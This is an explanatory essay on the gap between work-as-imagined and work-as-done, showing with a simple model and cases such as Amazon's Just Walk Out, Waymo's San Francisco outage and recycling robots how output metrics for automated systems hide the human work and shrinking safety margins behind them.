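# Work-as-imagined and work-as-done: what performance figures for automated systems leave out

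## What do "work-as-imagined" and "work-as-done" mean?

Work-as-imagined and work-as-done are terms from safety research. Work-as-imagined is how designers, managers or regulators think people do a job or should do it. Work-as-done is how people actually do it, including the adjustments that conditions require. Researchers have applied the terms to hospitals, nuclear plants, aviation and emergency services, where staff improvise despite extensive written rules.

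The distinction also applies to how people judge automated systems. Companies and regulators usually rate such a system by its results, such as crashes per mile for a driverless car, tasks completed for an AI agent (a program that carries out multi-step jobs on a computer), or the share of a firm's code that an AI model wrote. People often help produce those results by answering the system's questions, correcting its output or preparing its inputs, but the published figures rarely record this work. Someone who attributes the results to the machine alone is relying on work-as-imagined, which may differ from work-as-done.

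### From French ergonomics to resilience engineering

The idea grew out of a problem with aptitude tests, which psychologists at a French research centre relied on to select adults for training courses. According to the website For Work / Against Work, André Ombredane, a neuropsychologist, and Jean-Marie Faverge, a statistician, examined the tests and found that they did not correspond to the characteristics of real work. Ombredane and Faverge (1955), in *L'analyse du travail* ("The analysis of work"), made the work itself the object of study, and French-speaking ergonomists regard the book as a foundation of their discipline. Their tradition separates the prescribed task, meaning the goal and method that the organisation lays down, from the activity, meaning what the worker does to reach the goal. The concern at first was mainly measurement rather than accidents, because the tests scored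 people against a version of the job that differed from the one they would be doing.

The English terms came into use with resilience engineering, a branch of safety research that studies how organisations cope with surprises and changing conditions. Its first symposium took place in Sweden in 2004. In *Can We Ever Imagine How Work Is Done?*, Hollnagel (2017) traces the idea to Ombredane and Faverge and cites a 2006 chapter by Sidney Dekker for the early discussion. In *The importance of understanding work-as-done*, Thompson, Shapiro and Ponton (2023) mention another precursor, the distinction between task and activity that Leplat and Hoc drew in 1983.

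Hollnagel's definition of work-as-imagined includes any explicit or implicit assumption about how work should be done, so it doesn't apply only to managers. A worker who plans her own morning is also imagining work, but she is there when the plan fails and can revise it within minutes. A designer can't make such quick corrections when imagining work that strangers will do later, in another building. Hollnagel gives this distance in time and place at least as much weight as the familiar conflict between managers and front-line workers, and designers of automated systems nearly always work at that distance.

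### Work as prescribed and as disclosed

The human-factors practitioner Steven Shorrock makes finer distinctions. In *Proxies for work-as-done*, Shorrock (2020) observes that nearly everyone who tries to understand or redesign work looks at a proxy for it rather than the activity itself. Written rules, procedures and checklists are one proxy, called work-as-prescribed. What people say or report about how they work is another, called work-as-disclosed. Thompson and colleagues count nine proxies in his later writing, including work-as-measured and work-as-judged.

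Suppose a delivery driver's handbook requires a photograph of every parcel on its doorstep. This rule is work-as-prescribed. A planner in the office assumes that the driver follows it at each stop in two minutes, which is work-as-imagined. In practice, the driver leaves half the parcels for one street with a shopkeeper who is always in, because thieves have been following the van. This is work-as-done. When a supervisor asks, the driver claims to have followed the handbook, which is work-as-disclosed.

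Such gaps have causes other than fear of a reprimand. Shorrock (2020), in *Three spaces for work-as-disclosed*, lists fear alongside lack of knowledge (people who do not do the work also talk about it) and the difficulty of putting technical detail into words. Habit also contributes. Shorrock (2017), in *The archetypes of human work*, describes a "messy reality" of adjustments, compromises and workarounds, which are informal practices that depart from the prescribed procedure to get the work done. Insiders can become so used to these that they stop noticing them and seldom report them. Thompson and colleagues therefore prefer observation to interviews. An employee may describe the day as a list of finished tasks, while an observer also sees how the person handled competing demands.

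A company's statement of how often its staff help an automated system is an example of work-as-disclosed. The stated number can be lower than the actual one even if no one lied.

### Why the two always differ

Every procedure assumes certain conditions, including the tools, staffing, time and weather people will have when they follow it. Hollnagel calls these assumed conditions the "World-as-Imagined" and attributes the gap between work-as-imagined and work-as-done to them. Makers of computer chips and medicines spend heavily to control their conditions almost completely, because even small discrepancies are expensive for them, but most other industries can't do this. Hollnagel also claims that nobody can prescribe work precisely even in principle, which is an argument rather than a finding. US aviation law does accept that rules can't cover every situation in practice. The NASA report *Human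 Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation* (Holbrook, Stewart and colleagues, 2019) quotes a federal regulation that lets a pilot in command deviate from any rule in the same part of the regulations, as far as an in-flight emergency requires.

Rewriting the procedure to match current practice does not help for long, because practice changes as demands and resources change.

Managers have historically treated work-as-imagined as the right way to do a job. Under Frederick Taylor's "scientific management", engineers analysed a task to find the most efficient method, trained workers to follow it exactly, and used pay to secure compliance. They considered any other method less effective. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, respond that there is ample evidence that non-compliance can be safer than following the rules, particularly in non-standard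 situations. They point to the two fatal Boeing 737 MAX accidents, in which software that the pilots had not been told about, and had no procedure for, put the aircraft into a dive.

A departure from work-as-imagined may be a needed adjustment or a hazard, and you have to know the circumstances to tell which. Thompson and colleagues describe a worker who stays efficient by adapting to a shortage of resources but leaves extra work for people later in the process. Hollnagel wants organisations to keep the variability of work-as-done "within acceptable limits", which implies that some of it is unacceptable.

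### A measured gap: arrival routes into US airports

Airliners approach major US airports along published arrival routes, which are strings of waypoints with altitude and speed restrictions. A NASA team compared recorded flight tracks with these routes. Holbrook and colleagues report that, of more than 10 million flights into 32 US airports, 12.4% fully complied with the vertical and lateral profiles. The tolerances were within 300 feet of the altitude restriction at a waypoint and within one mile of the route's centreline.

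So at least 8.7 million flights departed from the route somewhere, though that figure depends on how "fully" is defined. *Objective Assessment Method for RNAV STAR Adherence*, by Stewart and Matthews, describes the method as applied to an earlier set of 24 airports. To count, a flight had to pass within one nautical mile of every waypoint on its path and meet every altitude restriction. The researchers divided the number of flights that did so by all arrivals at the airport. A flight that skipped a single waypoint failed, even if the pilot was correctly following a controller's instruction to turn early. By this strict measure, the median for 2016 was 0% at Denver, and the best airport, Memphis, reached a little over 20% (the paper gives both 21% and 24%).

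The tracks record where each aircraft flew but not what anyone on board or on the ground was thinking. Holbrook and colleagues note that questions remain about the reasons for the mismatch, and therefore about how to interpret it. They suggest that some deviations may be necessary adaptations, for instance to avoid storms.

*Variables Influencing RNAV STAR Adherence*, by Stewart, Matthews and colleagues, examined the conditions associated with departures from arrival procedures. Missed altitudes were most strongly associated with the size of the altitude restriction, the steepness of the path and the merging of routes. Lateral departures were associated with conflicts between merging flights, the number of speed restrictions and the flow of arriving traffic. The researchers interpreted these results as showing where the procedures are too inflexible for the variability of normal operations.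 If they are right, many departures are adjustments to procedures that fit the conditions poorly, although a correlation cannot establish why any one crew left the route.

For the other evidence, Stewart and Matthews coded 377 reports that pilots had filed about these routes with a national safety reporting system. Among the altitude deviations, 35% involved confusion over the autopilot or the flight management system, the onboard computer that holds the programmed route. Controllers' communications, course instructions and changes to the route accounted for 26%, the design of the procedure for 13% and misread charts for 9%. Manual errors and unknown causes made up the rest. These causes include both human error and reasonable responses to instructions. Because pilots report selectively, these shares can't be assumed to hold across millions of radar tracks.

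A departure can also be dangerous, whatever its motive. Controllers can protect an aircraft on the published route from other traffic because they know its trajectory. Stewart and Matthews list a loss of separation that ends in a midair collision as a possible risk of leaving the route. Yet Holbrook and colleagues put the probability of being in a fatal accident on a commercial jet passenger flight at 2 in 10 million, so departures this common evidently end in disaster very seldom. The compliance rate cannot show whether they make flying safer.

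What an analyst does next with the non-compliant flights depends partly on which of two approaches they take, which Hollnagel calls Safety-I and Safety-II. Under Safety-I, safety means that as few things as possible go wrong, so analysts look for the causes of failures and treat human variability as a threat. Under Safety-II, it means that as many things as possible go right, so analysts study everyday work, because they think things go right partly through people's constant adjustments to conditions. Holbrook and colleagues lean towards Safety-II and asked pilots and controllers what they do on routine flights, but they call the two approaches complementary.

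### What automation leaves to people

If people fill the gap between plan and conditions, one might hope to automate the people away. In 1983 the British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why this tends to disappoint, in a paper titled "Ironies of Automation". By an irony she meant a solution that enlarges the problem it was supposed to solve. Hollnagel and Dekker summarise three of them:

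- The more advanced a control system is, the more crucial the human operator's contribution becomes.
- A designer who sets out to remove the operator ends up handing that same person whatever jobs the designer found no way to automate, and frequently gives too little help with them.
- The designer brings in automatic control because it is more reliable or cheaper than the operator, and the organisation then asks the operator to monitor whether it is working.

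Monitoring takes skill. People who do not understand the process will not know what to look for on the display and will be of little use when they have to take over.

The tasks left to people are the ones that were hard to automate, not a random sample of the old job. A machine's share of the tasks can therefore climb towards 100% while the few that remain with people are the hardest. A performance figure that simply counts tasks gives each of these the same weight as an easy one.

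Hollnagel and Dekker draw the sweeping conclusion from this that systems mostly function because human variability compensates for deficiencies in their design. They support it with cases and argument but do not estimate how much people compensate. A buyer or regulator would need to know that amount for any particular fleet of cars or software agent, and it could be large or close to nothing.

### Four working terms

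Suppose a robot vacuum cleaner's app reports that 95% of the floor was cleaned this week. That figure is an output metric, a measure that records only results and not who produced them or how. The robot and the household form a joint system, which is the automation and the people who support it, measured as one unit. The 95% is the joint system's result, although the app displays it under the robot's name.

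Before each run, the owner of a robot vacuum picks socks and cables up off the floor and shuts the door to the room with the fringed rug. This is adaptive work, which is anything people do, including preparation and prevention, to make an automated system succeed where it would otherwise stall or fail. The term "intervention" is narrower in one respect, because it covers only human actions that respond to, correct, replace or stop an action by the automation. Pulling the robot out when it gets stuck under the sofa is both an intervention and adaptive work. Picking up the socks is adaptive work but not an intervention, because the robot has not yet done anything to correct.

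Interventions don't always help, either. If an impatient owner lifts the robot out of a corner it was about to leave, the owner gains nothing and may make the robot lose its map of the room.

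## How can a good result hide the human work behind it?

A robot vacuum's app may report 95% of the floor cleaned whether the robot finished without help or its owner had to free it from under the sofa twice. Output metrics in general have this ambiguity, and a small model helps show how large it can be.

### Three systems with the same score

Let p be the probability that the automation gets a task right when nobody intervenes. This is its unaided performance. People put some of its failures right before they count as failures, and the share they put right is the recovery rate, r. The success rate that an outsider observes, S, is the sum of the tasks the automation got right alone and the failures that people rescued:

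S = p + (1 − p)r

Suppose the automation succeeds alone on 95% of tasks and people recover 98% of the rest. They rescue 0.05 × 0.98, or 4.9% of all tasks, which brings S to 99.9%. Two very different systems reach the same figure. Per 10,000 tasks:

| System | p | r | Right without help | Rescued by people | Failures left | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.98 | 9,500 | 490 | 10 | 99.9% |
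| B | 0.99 | 0.90 | 9,900 | 90 | 10 | 99.9% |
| C | 0.999 | 0 | 9,990 | 0 | 10 | 99.9% |

The automation in system A fails fifty times as often as the automation in system C, but a buyer who sees only "99.9%" can't tell which system they are being offered. Rearranging the formula gives r = (S − p)/(1 − p), so for every p from zero up to 99.9%, some recovery rate produces the same score. At p = 0, the automation gets nothing right and people do all the work. The buyer can therefore infer from S only that p is no higher than S.

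So far the model assumes that people only ever help. Let h be the share of the automation's good results that people spoil, like the vacuum owner who lifts the robot out of a corner it was about to leave. Then:

S = p(1 − h) + (1 − p)r

S does not set an upper limit on the automation's own success rate either. Suppose the automation alone would succeed on 9,999 tasks in 10,000, but nervous staff spoil one good result in every 1,000. In 10,000 tasks, they ruin about ten and can rescue at most one, so S is again about 99.9%, lower than the automation's own 99.99%.

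Suppose an automated system gets a share p of cases right, and people fix a share r of its failures but spoil a share h of its good results. They raise the success rate only if (1 − p)r is larger than ph. If r is 0.90 and p is 0.95, they must spoil fewer than about one good result in 21. If p is 0.999, they must spoil fewer than about one in 1,110. The same staff, working the same way, can therefore improve the first system and make the second worse.

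### Where the model fails

For a finished batch of tasks, the formula holds exactly if you know which tasks the automation would have got right alone. This is hard to know, because someone who takes over early never finds out whether the machine was about to correct itself. Analysts therefore have to estimate p by other means, which a later section covers.

The model also sorts every task into success or failure, so a misspelt name on a parcel counts as much as a lost parcel. It also assumes that someone notices every failure. If nobody catches a mistake, the task is recorded as a success, so the published figure is higher than the true S.

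Using the formula for prediction is riskier, because r may change when p does. If engineers improved system A until p reached 0.99 and staff still recovered 98% of failures, S would rise to 99.98%. But the failures that remain after an improvement are often the hard ones, as Bainbridge's argument about leftover tasks implies. If the recovery rate dropped to 0.90 as a result, system A would have the same p and r as system B. The automation would fail a fifth as often as before, but the published figure would not change. The recovery rate can also fall because people are overloaded, which affects the safety margin discussed in the next section.

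The model's last weak point is that it treats p as a property of the machine. The vacuum's p is higher in a tidy flat than among socks and cables, so a person who tidies the floor raises p before r comes into play. Even someone who knew p exactly could overrate the machine if they forgot that a person had tidied the floor.

### Where the work drops out of the record

A good result can hide human work at several points. Some of this work happens before the software starts, so a log that begins when the software does won't record it. *Behind the Curtain*, an article from the US Social Science Research Council's Just Tech programme, describes how a laboratory made a demonstration video of a robot appearing to complete a task on its own. Engineers had arranged the room around the robot's limits, guided its movements by hand, and sometimes done the task for it. According to Future Skills Centre's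 *AI in context*, farmers must also put resources into making their data readable by machines before they can get the promised benefits of crop-management tools.

People also choose which cases the automation gets. The robot video showed one success, lasting about a second, and left out months of failed attempts. In routine operation, the choice can be innocent. Suppose a sorting machine reads 99.9% of printed parcel labels correctly and 95% of handwritten ones, and half the parcels have each kind. Its success rate is 97.45%. If a clerk starts taking handwritten parcels off the belt, the rate rises to 99.9%, although the machine hasn't changed. This is a sensible way to run a depot, and the new figure is accurate for printed labels. It misleads only a buyer who plans to put handwritten parcels through the machine.

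Other corrections happen after the machine produces its output but before anyone logs a result. Roosevelt Forward's *Patchwork Nation* (2025) mentions workers who catch mistranslations in applications for permits and benefits. If a worker fixes the text before saving the file, the file shows a correct translation and no sign of the original error.

Some help is recorded under another name. The Future Skills Centre also reports that shop staff guide confused customers through self-checkouts and step in when the equipment in the aisles fails. If a shop books that time as customer service, it can truthfully state that its checkouts needed no interventions, even if staff logged every minute, because its definition of an intervention excludes that work.

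Finally, people can correct the result after the machine has finished. *Pseudo-Automation* (2024), a study of frontline retail work, gives the example of workers who mop up the water that an automatic floor cleaner leaves behind. If the machine's log records only the area covered, it will be the same whether or not anyone mopped.

### Ghost work and patchwork

Researchers who study labour also examine this hidden work, but they mostly ask who does it and what they get for it, and less often how much it inflates a performance figure.

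The anthropologist Mary L. Gray and the computational social scientist Siddharth Suri named one kind of hidden human work in their 2019 book *Ghost Work*. Just Tech's *Data Work and Its Layers of Invisibility* describes ghost work as the undervalued human labour that goes into developing and maintaining the automation of websites and apps. People do this work as short, on-demand tasks through platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk or specialised companies such as Sama. The article reports that people who generate and label training data earn under $2 an hour, and that ordinary users often check a system's output without pay.

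Ghost work includes both labeling pictures for training, which raises the p of a future version, and checking today's output before it reaches the customer, which contributes to today's r. The same person may do both in one shift, so a company and its critics can easily argue about different activities without realizing it.

Roosevelt Forward disputes technology designers' presentation of such labour as temporary or transitional. If the designers were right, leaving it out of a figure would be a small error that disappeared over time. But the article notes that a decade ago contractors in the Philippines removed violent images from social media sites, and today contractors in Kenya remove the same kind of material from the data that companies use to train AI models. This is decent evidence that the type of work persists in the industry. It doesn't show whether a particular product will stop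 needing human help, as some surely do. To judge that, you would need the product's rate of human help over several years.

In *The Future Is Rosie?*, Riek and Irani (2025) apply the word "fauxtomation" to advanced robots that depend on "robot wranglers", people who steer the machines from behind the scenes or hurry after them to fix breakdowns. They write that many deployed robots are like this but offer no count, and they describe their article as, in a sense, a motivated literature review in support of workers. They also cite an older finding by Lucy Suchman and Susan Leigh Star that workers' repairs make systems appear to run as managers expect. Successful work-as-done can therefore leave work-as-imagined looking correct. Anyone designing a measurement should also remember Suchman's caution that making hidden work visible can bring the workers more surveillance and control.

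*Patchwork* (Fox and colleagues, 2023) provides the closest observation of such repair. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the researchers carried out participant observation and interviews at two sites of waste labour in the United States, one in recycling and one in airport sanitation. *AI and Essential Labor* (Spektor, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2021) names these fields. The researchers found workers continually calibrating, troubleshooting and repairing the new machines. They call this labour patchwork, the human work in the space between what AI purports to do and what it accomplishes. According to the summary in *Pseudo-Automation*, they distinguish compensating, observation and collaborative patchwork, and workers who nudge a bottle so that a recycling robot can grip it are also doing patchwork.

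*Inside Recycling Facilities and the Robots that "Run" Them*, an account from the researchers' university (Moody College of Communication), describes the recycling plant in more detail. Robots there recognise valuable plastics, such as milk jugs and detergent bottles, and lift them out with suction. Their makers intended them to work without people, but a human sorter stood beside their cage nearly all the time, collecting the valuable plastic they dropped or missed. Workers had arranged among themselves to check the robots every 10 minutes, and had built their own tools for freeing stuck material. None of this work was in a training manual, and they did it on top of their existing jobs for no extra pay, although the researchers also found that they were proud of it.

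If the plant judged its robots by the weight of sorted plastic, it would credit them with what the sorter caught. The research doesn't establish how much that was. It consists of dozens of hours of observation and interviews at one plant, plus the airport site, and the published accounts don't give the share of bottles that the robots missed. So we learn that r was above zero and that somebody worked hard to keep it there, but we can't estimate p.

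Someone relying on the press would have learned even less. Before the fieldwork, one of the researchers and a student collected 50 articles on automation in the recycling industry from the previous five years. None included a worker's perspective. The journalists had quoted chief executives, technology designers and facility managers.

### The dispute over Amazon's Just Walk Out shops

Just Walk Out is Amazon's system for shops without checkouts. A customer identifies herself at the entrance, takes what she wants and leaves. Cameras and other sensors register which products she took, and the receipt arrives later. In April 2024 Amazon said it was removing the system from the 30 US grocery stores that used it, and news outlets around the world reported that people had needed to review about 700 of every 1,000 sales.

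The number predates the headlines, and its wording changed as it was repeated. It came from *How Amazon's Big Bet on 'Just Walk Out' Stumbled*, which Theo Wayt published in The Information in May 2023. *Amazon ends AI powered store checkout which needed 1000 video reviewers* (2024) quotes the original sentence, which put the rate in mid-2022 at "about 700 human reviews per 1,000 sales", against an internal target of 20 to 50. It also quotes Wayt's statement that more than 1,000 people in India worked on the system, some of them reviewing transactions and labelling video for training. By April 2024, the rate had become 700 of every 1,000 sales in Sherin Shibu's article for Entrepreneur. That is a different claim, because 700 reviews could cover far fewer than 700 sales if reviewers looked at some difficult baskets several times.

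Amazon replied in a post by Dilip Kumar, a vice president and one of the system's inventors. He denied that Just Walk Out relied on human reviewers watching remotely. He wrote that staff labelled and annotated shopping data to improve the models, but did not watch live video to generate receipts.

Kumar said more in an interview with Del Rey (2024), *Amazon's co-inventor of 'Just Walk Out' tech*. He explained that the algorithms attach a confidence level to each conclusion about who took what. When confidence falls below a threshold, a person may verify the session, and people also sample some of the sessions close to the threshold. Kumar said this happened for "a very small percentage" of videos as part of producing receipts, but he declined to give the share. Asked about the figure of 700 in 1,000, he said it sounded high and was "probably a combination". In the early days of the large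 stores, his team had annotated a significant portion of transactions afterwards for training.

The two sides are closer than the headlines suggested. Amazon had already acknowledged to The Information in 2023 that the staff in India both labelled footage and validated some transactions, though it disputed their exact number. Its denial of live viewing is also compatible with human checks on receipts, because the receipt comes after the shopper has left and someone can check a recording in between. How the 700 reviews divided between training and receipts remains in dispute. Reviews for training improved a later p, while checks on receipts were part of r that day. Amazon's post mentions only annotation as the job of its staff, so it leaves out the receipt checks, which matter for r. The viral version of the number is wrong in the opposite direction, because it counts every review as a rescue.

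Even if all 700 had been checks on receipts, p would still be unknown, because a reviewer may agree with the machine. Suppose each review covered a different sale and the unreviewed receipts were all correct. If reviewers had to correct 10 receipts, the system alone was right on 990 sales in 1,000, but if they had to correct 300, it was right on only 700. The review rate measures how often people looked, and the machine may have been right but unsure most of the time.

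Amazon also says in its post that Just Walk Out shops had sold over 18 million items, and that the first one at Lumen Field, a stadium in Seattle, reported 85% more transactions and 112% more sales per game. These sales figures can't settle the argument. Two stadium shops could each make 1,000 sales and send out 999 correct receipts, with people checking 700 of them in one shop and 20 in the other. Customers in both would skip the queue and get the right bill, so sales would rise equally. The difference would appear in the wage bill, and perhaps in how long receipts take to arrive. Sales figures are useful to a retailer who wants to know if shorter queues bring in money, which is presumably why Amazon publishes them. Settling the argument would require knowing how many receipts people checked, and how many of those they changed, before customers received them.

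Amazon's later decisions don't settle the question either. It kept the technology in smaller venues and gave large grocery stores smart carts instead. Kumar said that people doing a big weekly shop want a running total and that carts cost less. An Amazon spokesman added that changes to the grocery stores' layout and product range would have required significant retraining of Just Walk Out. These are ordinary commercial reasons, but the move also changed the cases the system handles. If small baskets are easier to track, its accuracy will have improved without any change in the algorithms.

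In January 2026 Amazon announced that it would close its own Go and Fresh shops but keep investing in Just Walk Out and offer it increasingly to other businesses, according to Storyboard18's *Amazon to shut Go and Fresh stores*. It still promotes the system by its results. PYMNTS's *Amazon Brings Just Walk Out Tech to Pop-Up Stores* (2026) relays a 47% rise in sales per game at Lumen Field and a fall in waiting times at a Florida hospital from 25 minutes to 3, but gives no figure for human review. In January Amazon was also launching a checkout lane for festivals and pop-up shops that identifies goods by radio tags. This should leave reviewers with much less to work out, but someone has to make sure every item is tagged before customers arrive.

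## Why is the safety margin smaller than the figures suggest?

Systems A, B and C in the previous section each fail on one task in 1,000. If a regulator allows two failures in 1,000, all three have the same measured margin, which is the distance between the recorded result and the limit. The safety margin is how much worse conditions can become before the joint system starts to fail, or in this case exceeds the limit, and nobody can work it out from the 99.9% success rate.

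Suppose the staff are exhausted or outnumbered one day, and the recovery rate r falls to 0.5 wherever people help. The automation in system A gets 50 tasks in 1,000 wrong, so 25 failures get through. System B has 5 failures. System C still has 1, because nobody was helping it.

Conditions can also get harder for the automation. If the automation in each system fails twice as often and staff can't rescue more tasks than before, system A's automation makes 100 mistakes per 1,000 tasks, people still catch only 49, and the other 51 become failures.

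| System | Failures per 1,000, normal day | r falls to 0.5 | Automation fails twice as often, no extra rescues | Lowest r that stays within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 25 | 51 | 0.96 |
| B | 1 | 5 | 11 | 0.80 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 2 | none needed |

System A's staff normally recover 98 of every 100 failures. If they miss just two more, they use up the whole margin.

Human help doesn't necessarily make a system fragile. If system A's staff had time to spare, they could correct 98 of the 100 mistakes, leaving 2 failures, the same as in system C. And if unfamiliar weather cut system C's unaided performance from 0.999 to 0.95, system C would have 50 failures per 1,000 and nobody to catch them. Woods and Cook (1998), in *Characteristics of Patient Safety*, explain that accidents are rare, despite many opportunities for failure, because people detect failures in the making and recover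 from them. The margin therefore depends on how much time, attention and skill those people have to spare.

### Drift towards the boundary

The safety researcher Jens Rasmussen argued that organisations tend to use up this kind of reserve without anyone deciding to. *Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) describes work as taking place within three boundaries. Beyond the first, the organisation fails economically; beyond the second, the workload is more than people will accept; and beyond the third, performance is no longer acceptable and accidents happen.

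Managers press for efficiency, which moves work away from economic failure, and workers look for methods that take less effort, which moves it away from overload. Both pressures also move work towards the accident boundary. People keep trying small variations in how they work, which Rasmussen compares to Brownian movement, the random jitter of particles in a fluid. Under the two pressures, these variations add up to a drift towards the boundary, which safety campaigns push against.

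Rasmussen supports this with court reports on several disasters, including Chernobyl, Bhopal and the ferry that capsized at Zeebrugge. At Zeebrugge, people in different parts of the shipping company made separate decisions about matters such as cargo, passenger numbers and schedules. Each was trying to cut costs locally, and none could see how the decisions combined. These cases make the mechanism plausible, but court reports cover only organisations that had an accident, so we can't learn from them how many others drifted just as far without one, or noticed the drift and reversed it.

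Rasmussen later developed the model with the physician Richard Cook in *Going solid* (Cook and Rasmussen, 2005), which represents the current state of an organisation as an "operating point" that moves inside the three boundaries. Nobody knows exactly where the accident boundary is, since only accidents reveal it unambiguously, so organisations set a more cautious limit inside it. When they occasionally cross that limit and nothing bad happens, they are tempted to move it outwards. Cook and Rasmussen call this marginal creep and expect it after long periods without accidents, so a good record can lead people to give up some of their margin.

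The record may also look steadier than the conditions behind it. Cook (2015), in *A brief look at Going Solid and the Dynamics of Safety*, points out that organisations can adjust their resources to offset regular movements of the operating point, which then appears stable. A restaurant that calls in a second chef every Saturday may serve dinner on time all week. Someone who looks only at serving times won't learn that Saturdays are harder, or what would happen if the second chef were ill.

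### Stretched systems and saturation

Safety researchers call the tendency to use up spare capacity the law of stretched systems. It is often associated with David Woods, but Cook and Rasmussen credit it to Hirschhorn, whom they quote as saying that "every system always operates at its capacity". As soon as an improvement or new technology arrives, people stretch the system to take advantage of it. For example, a hospital that gets faster scanners may book more scans rather than give its staff longer breaks.

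The word "always" makes the law too strong, and it is better read as a tendency. Cook and Rasmussen themselves write that hospital units usually have some slack, which lets one unit absorb another's overload. It makes sense to check in each case how far the tendency has gone.

If it goes far enough, the result is saturation, meaning more requests for human help than the available people can handle. "Going solid" is nuclear-power slang for a steam boiler that has filled completely with liquid. The boiler normally contains both steam and water, and without the steam it suddenly behaves differently and becomes hard to control. Cook and Rasmussen argue that something similar happens when every unit of a hospital is full.

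They describe a large US hospital where an operation was nearly over, but the recovery room had no space for the patient. Someone in the recovery room was waiting for an intensive care bed. The patient in that bed was well enough for an ordinary ward, but the ward bed was still taken by a man who was ready to go home and waiting for a relative to collect him. One late relative could hold up an operating theatre. The hospital stayed in this condition for about five weeks.

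If a few beds had been empty, the same delay would have affected only one ward. Performance can therefore stay good as the reserve shrinks and then deteriorate abruptly. The financial figures may even improve, because the hospital spreads its fixed costs over more patients. Cook and Rasmussen say that going solid doesn't directly produce accidents, but makes them more likely and harder to recover from. Their model is descriptive and illustrated by cases, and they acknowledge that there is little research on where an organisation's operating point is at any given time.

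### How good figures can use up the reserve

Applied to automation, these ideas suggest a loop in which managers credit good results to the machine, then cut the support staff or add machines without adding staff. The remaining people work harder and still catch most failures, so the results stay good and seem to justify doing the same again. The reserve shrinks each time, but output metrics don't measure it.

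Suppose a company runs 3,000 driverless vehicles and has 70 agents on duty to help them. Each vehicle sends two help requests an hour, and each request takes an agent 30 seconds. That makes 6,000 requests an hour, or 50 hours of work, so on average 50 agents are busy. Requests could rise by 40% before the average workload would occupy all 70.

If requests double to 12,000 an hour, the company needs 100 agents. Its 70 agents can answer only 8,400, so the backlog initially grows by 3,600 an hour. If each vehicle stops while it waits, that growth slows, because stopped vehicles make no new requests. After about an hour, roughly 900 vehicles would be stopped, and the other 2,100 would send only as many requests as the agents could answer. Each stop would last more than six minutes instead of 30 seconds. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes that stopped vehicles don't get in the way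 of others.

Now suppose the company expands to 4,000 vehicles but keeps the same 70 agents. On an ordinary day, about 67 of the agents are busy. If requests arrive at random, vehicles wait only about five seconds longer on average, which few passengers would notice. But the company can now absorb only a 5% increase in requests, down from 40%.

The company might argue, with good reason, that it could add vehicles without adding staff because the automation had improved. If better software had reduced requests to 1.5 an hour per vehicle, 4,000 vehicles would again keep 50 agents busy, restoring the 40%.

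However, this defence holds only on ordinary days. In an emergency that affects the whole city, every vehicle might make four requests an hour, even if it rarely makes any at other times. The company would then need 133 agents for 4,000 vehicles, compared with 100 for 3,000. To know its safety margin, the company has to estimate demand on its worst days as well as its average ones.

### The San Francisco power cut

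On 20 December 2025, a power cut disabled traffic lights across San Francisco. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) reported that 130,000 customers were without power at one point and that driverless taxis run by Alphabet's Waymo had stopped mid-ride. Videos showed several of them standing in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

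Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) gives the company's explanation. Its software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, but a car may occasionally request a confirmation check before crossing. This check is a form of remote assistance, in which a vehicle receives guidance from a distance but keeps control of its own driving. With signals out across the city, the cars made so many requests at once that a backlog formed, and in some cases the delayed responses added to congestion on streets that were already overwhelmed. Waymo attributes the gridlock primarily to the scale of the outage and the number of disabled lights.

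By this account, Waymo's remote assistance was saturated, and the surge in requests directly caused at least some of the delays. But the account is Waymo's own, and it suits the company to present its cars as competent but overcautious, even if admitting that its support operation fell behind is unflattering. Bloomberg Government, in a photo caption, described one car as unable to detect traffic lights, which would be a software failure rather than a wait for confirmation. Waymo did not disclose in its post how many requests the cars made, how many agents were on duty, how many cars stalled or how long they waited. Without those numbers, nobody can calculate how close the service was to saturation the day before.

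The post offers some support for one part of the loop. Waymo writes that it established the confirmation protocols during its early deployment, that they worked in smaller outages, and that it is now refining them to match its current scale. This suggests that the fleet had become too large for its rules on requesting help. The post isn't evidence that Waymo had cut staff, or that good safety figures had misled its managers.

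Waymo also reports that its cars successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. This output metric doesn't separate the crossings cars made alone from those a person confirmed. As with Amazon's reviews, a confirmation doesn't necessarily mean that the car would have made a mistake without it. Crashes per mile wouldn't describe the day any better, because a car blocking a junction adds no miles and may not hit anything. Stopping is probably safer for a car that is unsure and gets no answer, but hundreds of cars stopping this way can still obstruct a city.

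Stanford's Center for Internet and Society noted another problem, that some robotaxis were blocking others. To clear such a jam, someone may have to move particular cars first, which could be difficult if remote assistance treats every car as independent. The staffing example also treated requests as independent by giving each one its own 30 seconds. In a jam, an agent could answer ten cars that had nowhere to go while the car at the front still waited. The full hospital had the same difficulty with its beds.

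Waymo paused the service, told its cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to depots in waves. It has since begun telling the cars about regional outages so that they can cross dark junctions "more decisively". This should reduce requests, and therefore the risk of saturation, without new staff. Any added risk from making fewer checks depends on how often the checks were catching mistakes, and Waymo's post gives no figure for that.

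### Do people lose the skill to recover?

Having enough people on duty helps only if they can still do the work. Someone who relies on a machine may get worse at the task through lack of practice, which researchers call deskilling. The best-known recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the colon that can develop into cancer. Detection software marks suspicious spots on the screen, but when it misses one or is switched off, the doctor has to find adenomas without its help.

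Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021 and then used it on randomly scheduled days. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after its introduction, leaving out the first 100 procedures at each centre to give doctors time to get used to the tool. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

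Before AI was introduced, they found at least one adenoma or cancer in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, on days without AI, they did so in 145 of 648 (22.4%). The drop of 6 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. After adjustment for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still about 31% lower.

On days with AI, the detection rate was 25.3%, lower than the 28.4% from before the software was introduced, although the difference could be due to chance. A manager who compared only the days with and without AI after the introduction would conclude that the software had raised detection by about 3 points.

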